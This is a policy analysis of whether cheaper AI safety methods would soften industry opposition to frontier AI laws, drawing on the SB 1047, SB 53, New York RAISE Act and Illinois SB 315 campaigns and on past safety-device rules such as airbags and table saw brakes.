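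CEPS, the think tank that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets into a school, and only to companies that met none of the requirements already. That study assumed that 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, but Mueller had apparently applied the 17% to all AI investment. Applying it to a tenth of that investment would turn €31 billion into about €3 billion, and accounting for companies that already met some of the requirements would lower the total further.

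CEPS thinks the €400,000 figure comes from adding two numbers in the same study. Setting up a quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how a company makes its product) would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and keeping it running would cost another €71,400 a year. Adding the yearly cost to the top of the range gives about €400,000. A company that already has such a system would not pay the set-up cost again.

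Mueller stood by the figure, quoting the study's numbers to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. The Commission told the same outlet that a company paying that much would be a "truly exceptional case". Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the Commission had left these systems out of its assessment because most companies making AI already had them. The dispute is therefore mostly about step 3, since Mueller's figure is for a company that starts with none of these systems.

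Researchers still repeat both figures without saying that the figures assume a company starting from nothing. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses them to explain why companies might look for loopholes, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) uses them to argue for automating compliance. Neither figure helps estimate what SB 315 would cost, because the bill covers different products and imposes different duties.

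The Future Society's estimate is closer, because it covers general-purpose models. The organisation priced a strict draft of the AI Act that the European Parliament had proposed. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it estimated €362,500 for five staff working on evaluations for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. These costs total 1.34% of the €61 million needed to build the model.

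For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, the cost of complying rose by a factor of 1.7 to about €1.4 million, while the investment rose by a factor of 33 to nearly €2 billion. Complying therefore cost only 0.07% of the investment.

The Future Society favors stricter rules and used these percentages to argue for them. It counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a company can use the same chips for later models. The percentages would be higher if it had counted only the cost of using the chips for one model. The Future Society also guessed what outside evaluators would charge in a mature market, since academics and non-profits were doing most of that work at the time.

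### How earlier forecasts turned out

Economists have checked forecasts like these in other fields. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted with actual direct costs for 28 rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

Forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were less one-sided. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, these forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. Regulators often got the total cost wrong because they misjudged how much pollution a rule would remove.

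An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covers 25 rules and explains the method. The team used only the agencies' own forecasts, since companies have a motive to exaggerate. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within its margin of error or within 25% of it. They found five main reasons why forecasts run high:

- **Unexpected inventions.** Regulators expected scrubbers, which clean power-station smoke, to remove 80–85% of the sulfur dioxide. They typically removed about 95%.
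- **Less work than expected.** Some companies polluted less than regulators thought, and others did not comply. Spending under a 1976 rule on coke ovens fell far below the forecast, mainly because many companies did not do what the rule required.
- **Late changes to the rule.** Agencies often soften a rule just before issuing it without updating the forecast.
- **Cautious assumptions.** Agencies may estimate the highest plausible cost, partly to protect the rule in court.
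- **One-sided corrections.** Companies complain when a forecast is too low, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high.

A rule can cost companies less than forecast because they ignore it, because an agency weakens it, or because someone unexpectedly invents a cheaper way to comply. The public gets the same protection for less money only in the last case.

Harrington and colleagues also left out indirect costs, such as managers' attention and products that companies never developed, because nobody had measured them for individual rules. Their sample contained an unusually large share of rules that used tradable permits or fees, whose costs regulators tended to overestimate.

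A later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), looked at 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way than the agency had predicted. Only a few studies measured total cost, and the reviewers consider the older finding that cost forecasts tend to be too high only suggestive.

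The record supports lowering a cost forecast for a rule that companies can meet with new technology. It gives much less reason to lower the SB 315 figures, which are mostly salaries and fees. An adviser should give a range for the audit's price and not assume that it will fall.

### Which costs a cheaper method would reduce

Cutting a filter's overhead from 24% to 1% would not change any figure in the SB 315 table, because the act does not require a filter. The filter's cost becomes a compliance cost only if the company promises in its framework to run one. Even then, a cheaper filter reduces the cost the law adds only if the company would not have run one otherwise.

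SB 315 also lets such a company promise something less expensive. A bill that required every frontier developer to block requests for help with weapons would remove that choice, so cheaper filters would reduce its cost much more than SB 315's.

Software that automatically recorded when each safeguard was running could also reduce the cost of the audit, because the auditor and the company's staff would need fewer hours to check. Halving both the audit fee and the staff time would save $1.4 million, or 41% of the extra cost in the example. Cheaper evaluations would reduce the cost of the risk assessments behind the transparency reports, but this would not lower the extra cost of SB 315 for a company that already makes those assessments for California.

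Marino and Lane propose automating much more, with one program, the Inspector, that checks an AI system against the law and another, the Mechanic, that repairs whatever fails the check. They set out design goals and ways to test such programs but did not build them. One obstacle is that the Inspector would need reliable information from outside suppliers, for example about training data, and researchers do not yet know how to verify it remotely.

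Software would do little to reduce the remaining costs. Someone with legal training still has to decide, within 72 hours, whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. The agency's fee depends on its spending, and a person still has to investigate any anonymous complaint.

Making a safeguard cheaper would not lower a company's risk of lawsuits or protect its trade secrets, though a better safeguard might lower the lawsuit risk by preventing harm. SB 315 lets a company black out secrets in what it publishes, but the company has to describe and justify each redaction. It also has to show the auditor the unredacted documents, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

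## Finding out what the opposition is about

On the assumptions used above, SB 315 would cost a developer that already complies in California and New York about $3.4 million a year. Cheaper safety methods should reduce opposition only from companies that fight such bills because of the cost. An adviser can find out why a company opposes a bill by comparing what it wrote before and after legislators amended the bill.

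### Sorting the objections

Most objections to AI safety bills fall into five classes.

| Objection | Typical complaint | What would answer it | Would cheaper safety methods help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | Audits, lawyers and paperwork cost too much | Fewer duties, or cheaper ways to perform them | Yes, if the bill requires the method |
| Legal liability | A court could blame the developer for what a stranger does with its model | A narrower liability clause | Only if they also prevent more harm |
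| Limits on releasing models | Developers could no longer publish models for others to alter | An exemption, or safeguards that survive alteration | Rarely |
| Fear of precedent | This law will lead to stricter ones | Little that the bill's text can offer | No |
| Conflict between jurisdictions | Congress should decide, or the states will contradict each other | Matching state laws, or a federal one | No |

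The adviser can then work through the letters in order:

1. Collect the opponents' letters and note which version of the bill each one addresses.
2. Split each letter into separate objections, assign each to a class, and mark the one that gets the most space.
3. List what legislators changed before the next round of letters.
4. Check whether each opponent dropped, repeated or replaced the objections that the changes addressed.
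5. Check whether the opponent's formal position moved, for example from "oppose" to "oppose unless amended".

If legislators remove the cause of an objection and the opponent softens its position, the objection was probably sincere. If the opponent keeps its position and gives a new reason, something else is driving the opposition.

Companies write these letters to persuade, and they may give a lawmaker different reasons in private. A trade association's letter also has to be acceptable to all its members. Some objections fit none of the five classes, such as claims that the danger is imaginary or that the bill covers the wrong models. The adviser should list these separately, because one of them may decide the outcome, as happened with SB 1047.

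### SB 1047: the first round of letters

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor each year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

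Business groups objected to SB-1047 early. In a letter of March 26, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the federal government should handle the matter and warned that the bill would add to a confusing mix of AI rules. Another coalition objected to an early draft in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. Its signatories complained about the expense of following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees for a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They also complained that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse a model, and that the resulting liability would gradually end the publication of the most capable open models.

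Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, told Wiener in a June letter that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also objected that developers could be held responsible for how other people used their technology, as Government Technology reported. Google warned lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. An adviser would have to ask Google which of the bill's duties would have that effect.

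The most detailed attack came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in a letter of August 2. It raised at least one objection in nearly every class:

- **Cost.** Start-ups would need expensive outside lawyers, and auditors would have no standard measures to work with.
- **Liability.** Company officers would have to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury, and the attorney general could order a model deleted.
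- **Release.** The bill set up a committee to write guidelines for open models but gave those models no protection.
- **Jurisdiction.** The bill would burden trade between states, which the firm considered unconstitutional.

The firm also complained that regulators had previously left software developers alone until they put a product on the market, and that SB 1047 "crosses that rubicon". This comes close to a fear of precedent, since the firm objected to the state intervening before a product was on the market as well as to how much it was asking of developers.

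### SB 1047: what changed after the amendments

In mid-August, legislators amended the bill in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". By August 23, the bill said that anyone who fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model would take over responsibility for it only if they spent $10 million or more doing so.

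One company became more favorable to the bill. Anthropic had offered to support it if legislators amended it, and wrote to the governor on August 21 that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic (2024) also called the compliance burden feasible for companies like itself. It had earlier worried mainly that the Division would write prescriptive guidance and enforce it before any harm occurred. It was still uneasy about how the state would supervise auditors, court orders sought before any harm, and short deadlines for reporting incidents.

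Anthropic also thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters did not focus enough, until late in the process, on burdens that did nothing to prevent catastrophes. This somewhat supports the idea that a lighter burden reduces opposition. But Anthropic was describing a drafting problem, and better drafting can remove a pointless duty without any progress in safety engineering.

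Other opponents didn't change their position. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued on August 23, the coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training but said they didn't address most of its core concerns. It criticized the new wording as it had the old. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that nobody knew what "reasonable assurance" meant, and the coalition now asked whether releasing a model could ever count as "reasonable care" if the developer couldn't rule out every future misuse.

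The coalition then asked for a veto on September 6. CalChamber (2024) put liability first, giving the example of a stranger who retrains a published model on chemical or biological weapons data that the developer had left out. It also opposed the shutdown switch and the requirement that cloud companies collect information about customers who might train large models. It mentioned "high compliance costs" once, in a list with inconsistent regulation and liability.

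Several other groups wrote in the same weeks. The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups signed a letter accepting that the amendments were in good faith but arguing that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) and the Consumer Technology Association wrote that the bill wrongly assumed standards existed for measuring the risks of these models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared both a patchwork of laws and duties that developers of open models might find impossible to meet.

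OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle questions of national security and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave the state. It didn't mention the cost of complying.

The table sorts the five fullest letters. Another reader might code a few of the cells differently.

| Letter | Cost | Liability | Release | Precedent | Jurisdiction |
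|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, before the amendments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hinted | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 21 | No | No | In passing | No | Main objection |
| NetChoice and others, August | In passing | Yes | No | No | No |
| SIIA, August 30 | No | Main objection | Yes | No | Yes |
| CalChamber, September 6 | In passing | Main objection | Yes | No | Yes |

Three of the five letters mention the cost of complying, but none describes it as the main problem or estimates what a company would spend. Liability and jurisdiction each come up in four. Judging by these letters, a cheaper filter would have addressed very little of the opposition to SB 1047.

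Better methods might have answered more of the objections. Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and SIIA all complained that nobody had agreed on how to test a model for catastrophic risk. This is an extreme form of the cost objection, because companies can't buy a test that doesn't exist. Data filtering also partly answers the coalition's example of the retrained model, because the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested held up against retraining. They used models far smaller than the ones the bill covered, but a developer who could show the same result would have a stronger defense in court.

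### The unspoken objection

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety who helped shape the bill, thought the letters left out the real motive. On an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded on August 19, 2024, he said many opponents worried less about the bill's details than about it being a first step towards shutting down AI development. He said they expected other states to follow California, so they wanted to stop any regulation of models there. He had noticed that the opposition grew louder even as legislators amended the bill.

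Calvin was a supporter describing his opponents' motives, so his account needs checking. It fits Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about crossing a line and the statements of groups that said no amendment could fix the bill. But people who object to a bill's basic design would write the same things even if they didn't fear what comes next. CalChamber also told the governor that it would support an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps one built on federal safety standards. A group that wanted to block all regulation might make that offer insincerely, so the test was how it would respond to the next bill.

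The fear was reasonable. Within two years, New York and Illinois had passed laws modeled on California's, and Illinois had added yearly audits. When the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who had helped shape the bill, said the next step would be for outsiders to judge the models' risks. Cheaper methods can't remove this fear. They might increase it, because a stricter requirement is easier to justify once companies can meet it cheaply.

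### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, giving a reason outside the five classes. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a company was using a system in a risky setting. He worried about holding back innovation but did not mention compliance costs or liability. He rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

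CalChamber had made the same complaint about model size near the end of its list. An adviser who counted only the most common objections would have missed the one the governor used.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates by size even more than SB 1047 did because it adds a revenue threshold to the computing threshold. CalChamber and two other trade groups pointed this out while legislators were considering the bill, quoting the governor's own expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. If size had been the decisive objection in 2024, I would expect Newsom to have hesitated in 2025.

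SB 53 partly met his request for rules that keep pace with the technology, because it requires a state agency to recommend new definitions to legislators every year. It also followed a report by experts he had appointed. But the larger differences were the duties the new bill left out.

### SB 53: a smaller bill and smaller complaints

*California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists what legislators dropped: the shutdown switch, the duties before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties tied to the cost of computing. Wiener's new bill also had no section making developers liable for catastrophes. It mainly required companies to publish a safety framework and follow it.

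Even this smaller bill shrank again before the final votes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) stated that legislators had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits planned for 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty, they:

- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- protected companies that make false statements in good faith;
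- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let companies send their summaries of internal risks to the state confidentially, instead of publishing them; and
- barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

None of these changes reflects a safety method that had become cheaper.

The objections changed with the bill. The table compares the main complaints about SB 1047 with what industry groups wrote about SB 53.

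| Complaint in 2024 | What SB 53 did | Complaint in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm done by others | Dropped the liability section | Asked for a clause excluding models that others had substantially modified |
| Shutdown switch | Dropped it | None |
| Audits without agreed standards | Dropped them | None |
| Threshold based on size | Kept it and added a revenue threshold | Repeated |
| State law instead of a federal one | Remained a state law, but let the state accept equivalent federal rules | Repeated |
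| Exposure of trade secrets | Allowed companies to black out secrets | Repeated |

CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a network of technology executives, took a joint position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53. They thanked legislators for "meaningful improvements" but asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. They also said that a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error and that a special whistleblower law for one industry was unnecessary. In 2024, CalChamber had called SB 1047 beyond repair.

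The public fight had become much quieter. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, companies took most of their complaints about paperwork, secrets and conflicting laws to Wiener's office instead of to the newspapers. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic backed the bill, which the state Senate had passed by 37 votes to none.

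The change in CalChamber's position suggests that its objections to liability and the shutdown switch were sincere. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which had both signed NetChoice's letter against SB 1047, also opposed SB 53. The Assembly committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest amendments. Still, fear of precedent, or opposition to regulation on principle, explains these two groups' opposition better. An adviser who treated all the opponents alike might offer concessions to groups that no concession could satisfy.

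### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The bill was stricter than SB 53 because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the agreed changes: a $500 million revenue threshold instead of one based on computing costs, lower penalties, and an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

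Accounts of New York's final RAISE Act disagree about whether it requires an audit. In an article cited below, the Illinois reporter Maggie Dougherty wrote that New York required a single independent audit when a developer became large enough for the law to cover it. But MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that the original bill's audit requirement was removed.

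The text supports MultiState's account. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the version the legislature first passed and replaces it with ten new sections, none of which has a heading about audits. The closest duty is disclosure. A large developer must state in its transparency reports how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Cost estimates for the act should use the 2026 text, since summaries of the 2025 version describe a law that never took effect.

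New York's rewriting weakened the bill, but it also answered the objection about conflicting rules across jurisdictions. Morrison Foerster found that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way, so a company can write one set of documents for both. Legislators can reduce the extra compliance cost by copying another state's wording, without waiting for engineers and without necessarily weakening the bill. New York copied the wording and weakened the bill at the same time, so nobody can tell how much opposition copying alone would have removed.

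### Illinois: a stronger bill with less opposition

SB 315 is unusual because it requires more of companies than SB 53 does but met less resistance. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Dougherty's (2026) Capitol News Illinois article, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

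In 2024, OpenAI insisted that the federal government should regulate frontier models. In April 2026, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction by adopting matching laws. OpenAI had objected to state laws partly because of inconsistency between them, and its objection faded once two states had matching laws, since a third would add little new conflict.

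TechNet still objected to the audits. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee in May that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Opponents of SB 1047 had made nearly the same complaint in 2024. Technical work could do more to answer this objection than any other in these four campaigns, because researchers can develop tests and auditing standards that different auditors would apply in the same way.

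The three bills with the best-documented campaigns compare as follows.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Highest penalty | 30% of the cost of training computing | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Yearly audits | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for exemptions | Supported |
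| Anthropic | Cautiously favorable | Supported | Supported |
| Main remaining industry complaint | Liability | Secrets, penalties and scope | Audits without standards |

### Comparing the stakes with the spending

An adviser can also look for clues in opponents' spending. Transformer reported that two political committees formed in the summer of 2025 to fight AI regulation. Meta created one for California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. OpenAI had also hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year.

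A group that cares only about compliance costs should spend no more than

*Q* × *C* × *n*

where *C* is the yearly cost of the rules to all the companies they cover, *n* is the number of years the rules would last, and *Q* is how far the spending lowers the chance that they pass. In the earlier example, a developer starting from nothing paid about $6 million a year for duties that largely overlap across the three states. Five such developers would pay about $30 million a year between them. If the rules would last five years and a campaign could cut their chance of passing by 20 percentage points, it would be worth at most $30 million.

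Spending $100 million instead would pay off for the opponents only if it lowered the chance of the rules passing by about 66 percentage points. Spending that much would suggest a motive other than avoiding the compliance costs in these laws. It would not show which motive, because a national committee also works on elections and on bills in many states, and its donors may want to prevent much stricter laws that nobody has written yet.

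A donor's identity can reveal more than the size of its donation. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor, so SB 315 would cost it nothing directly unless it trained frontier models itself. It told Wiener that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Its interest is in the value of those companies, which depends far more on expectations about future regulation than on the cost of one report.

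Liability and shutdown orders also involve much larger sums than paperwork. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have faced a penalty of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. At its current rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day. If a court order took its models offline for one day and it never recovered the sales, it would lose the equivalent of 54 years of SB 315's extra compliance cost. Companies therefore had good reason to fight hardest over the liability and shutdown clauses.

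### Why opposition fell

Industry opposition was much weaker in 2026 than in 2024. Cheaper safety methods could explain this, but so could weaker bills, changes in public concern, and laws already in force elsewhere.

There is little evidence that cheaper methods have softened opposition to AI regulation. The best-documented price cut, from the rebuilt classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described, appeared in 2026, after Newsom had signed SB 53. It could have influenced the debate in Illinois, but SB 315 doesn't require classifiers. No company or trade group said in the letters that it had softened its position because of a cheaper safeguard.

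A better, related explanation is that frontier developers were already doing much of what SB 53 required, as Anthropic told legislators. This is the route to regulation that Karnofsky hoped for. But in 2024 Anthropic had noted that Google and OpenAI had already adopted frameworks like the one in SB 1047, and both companies still opposed that bill. Prior adoption made the bill's central duty inexpensive to meet, but it did not outweigh the companies' other objections.

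The weakening of the bills explains the step from SB 1047 to SB 53 much better. The Assembly committee attributed the last round of cuts to opposition, CalChamber softened its position afterwards, and the complaints that disappeared were about duties that legislators had deleted. New York also went from a strict bill to a milder law. The explanation fails for Illinois, where the bill still won almost every vote after legislators restored audits.

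Public concern is harder to assess. In 2024, Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Calvin, recalled a poll in which about three-quarters of Californians backed SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it anyway, so public support was not enough. Incidents may have mattered more. NetChoice and its allies had called the harms in SB 1047 "entirely theoretical". Two years later, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, cited a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility that used AI. He also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release publicly.

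Sponsors have an incentive to stress such cases, and neither attack was on the scale that SB 1047 was meant to address. Nobody has shown that the attacks changed a vote. But opponents could no longer say that AI misuse was only theoretical, and that change fits the timing of the Illinois vote better than the price of any safeguard does.

Existing laws may also help explain the outcome in Illinois. By the time Illinois legislators voted, companies had done most of the work to comply with California's law, and few could argue that a law resembling two others would drive AI companies out of the state. This alone doesn't explain why companies accepted the audits. The low cost may have helped, since even a $20 million auditor's fee would be a tiny share of the largest developers' revenue.

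None of these campaigns directly tests whether cheaper methods help a bill pass. A fair test would need a bill that requires a specific safeguard, fails while the safeguard is expensive, and passes with the same text once it is cheap. All three enacted laws let companies choose their own safeguards. SB 1047 came closer because it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, but they could still have decided how.

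Anthropic's 2024 letter suggests that such a test might come once the industry has established which safety practices work. Anthropic thought that rules prescribing particular practices, as rules for aircraft and cars do, could make sense at that point, perhaps in two or three years. It didn't mention the price of those practices. A funder who wants to make such a law possible should therefore pay for evidence that a safeguard works across different companies' models, and for a test that an outside auditor can repeat, before paying to cut the safeguard's running cost from 1% to 0.1%.

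## What cheap fixes did to industry resistance in other fields

No AI bill has yet tested whether cheaper safeguards reduce opposition, but regulators in other industries have required safety devices for decades, some of them very cheap. If low cost reduces resistance, companies should have fought the rules requiring cheap devices less.

### How to use a past case as a test

Anyone checking the argument against a past case should record five things:

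1. The extra cost per car, saw or other unit, according to both the regulator and the companies.
2. Who opposed the rule and who supported it.
3. How long the fight lasted, from the first proposal until the rule took effect or died.
4. The reasons opponents gave, and anything they stood to lose but did not mention.
5. What ended the fight.

The cost to record is the extra cost of compliance, not the price of the device. Its size relative to the product's price also matters, since $100 is a larger burden for the maker of a $200 saw than for the maker of a $40,000 car.

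Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a cheap rule that nobody fought leaves little trace in court records or newspapers. They can show that low cost is not enough to end resistance, but not how often cheap rules pass without opposition.

### Seat belts and airbags

US law has required seat belts in new cars since January 1968. By then, carmakers had been fitting front lap belts as standard for about four years, so they had to change little to meet that part of the rule. Resistance came when regulators tried to make people wear the belts. Most 1974 models had an interlock that stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The device was cheap, but customers hated it, and by the end of 1974 their opposition had led Congress to bar regulators from requiring it.

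Airbags took much longer. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring restraints that would protect people without any action on their part. Over the next decade it issued, delayed and suspended versions of the rule, and in 1977 it ordered carmakers to comply starting with their 1982 models. Carmakers could install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and they planned to use the belts in about 99% of cars. Most of those belts would have been easy to detach. In 1981 a new administration cancelled the rule, reasoning that people would detach the belts and that the benefits might not justify a cost of about $1 billion, or roughly $100 a car, about 1% of the car's price.

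The cheap way of complying helped defeat the rule because it worked badly. A cheap AI filter that misses many attacks could likewise help defeat a bill that relies on it.

An insurance company challenged the cancellation, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 1983. The Court wrote that the carmakers had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". They objected to the cost and to having the government design their cars, and they doubted that buyers wanted airbags. Their resistance faded after regulators restored the rule in stages and buyers began to ask for airbags. By 1990, driver's-side airbags were standard in Chrysler's US-built cars. In 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats of all new cars from September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

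### The table saw brake

SawStop's device for table saws passes a small electrical signal through the spinning blade, detects the change when skin touches it, and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second. The system dates from 1999, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*.

In April 2003, people associated with SawStop asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require a system of this kind on all table saws. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) records the petition and the first formal step towards a rule, in October 2011. The commission published proposals in 2017 and 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would drop the rule, and it formally did so that September, more than 22 years after the petition. CPSC (2025) stated that it would have to publish a new proposal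 if it later decided to issue a rule.

The device was cheap compared with the injuries but expensive compared with the saws. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, counts about 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. That is about $73,000 per injury. In its analysis for the 2017 proposal, the commission expected saw prices to rise by several hundred dollars, enough to double the price of the cheapest models. The makers of those saws would have lost sales.

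Toolmakers also had reasons to resist that a cheaper brake would not have removed. SawStop held the patents, so under a rule its rivals would have needed a competitor's permission to sell saws. In 2017 a US trade body barred imports of a Bosch saw with a similar safety system because it infringed SawStop's patents. SawStop offered in 2024 to give up a key patent once the rule took effect, but by then the dispute was more than 20 years old. Lawsuits were another reason. In 2010 a jury awarded $1.5 million to a man injured by a Ryobi saw without such a brake. A company that starts selling a safer saw makes it easier for injured customers to argue that the old one was defective.

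The commission cited both cost and competition when it withdrew the rule. CPSC quoted its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, as saying that it would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". His statement covered several rules, but SawStop has belonged to a German company since 2017. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also recommended rolling back the proposal.

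A cheaper safety device also weakened the case for the rule. Toolmakers had switched to an improved blade guard under a voluntary standard. In a 2017 injury survey, CPSC staff found that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws with the older type of guard. They were unsure the result was correct, but if it was, the voluntary standard was already preventing many of the injuries the brake was meant to stop.

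If a single AI developer patents the cheapest way to meet a rule, its competitors have a reason to fight the rule even if the price is low. A funder can remove that reason by having the method published under a free license before legislators write the bill.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver does not. It is the closest of these cases to the AI argument because companies adopted it voluntarily before the government required it.

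In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make low-speed automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2022. About 90% of the vehicles made in 2022 had some form of automatic emergency braking, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety. NHTSA decided that the promise was not enough because most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 miles per hour, which the promise did not cover.

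The 2024 rule requires much more. In track tests, a car must avoid touching the vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and avoid pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The original deadline was September 2029.

The regulator estimates that the rule would cost $354 million a year, or about $23 per vehicle, according to *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. That is less than 0.06% of the price of a $40,000 car. The rule would prevent an estimated 362 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year, so it would cost less than $1 million per life saved, even without counting the injuries prevented.

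Carmakers fought the rule anyway. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, surveyed its members and estimated the cost at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. Even the lower figure is almost nine times the official estimate. NHTSA replied that the association's estimates included a display projected on the windshield and lidar, a laser-based sensor, neither of which the rule requires. NHTSA had assumed that most cars needed only better software and that 5% would need an extra radar. Bosch, a parts supplier, disputed how the agency had interpreted its information on this point. The agency answered that the benefits would far exceed the costs even if half of all cars needed the radar.

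The Alliance objected to the rule's requirements as well as its price. It wanted regulators to allow light contact at low speeds, to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five of seven attempts, and to permit a switch for turning the system off. NHTSA refused all three requests. The Alliance also wanted Europe's existing standard, which accepts a system that reduces the force of a crash without always preventing it. Alliance president John Bozzella wrote in a June 2024 letter to Congress, quoted in Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*, that NHTSA had "vastly underestimated" the changes needed. He added that the real issue was whether the benefits justified the expense.

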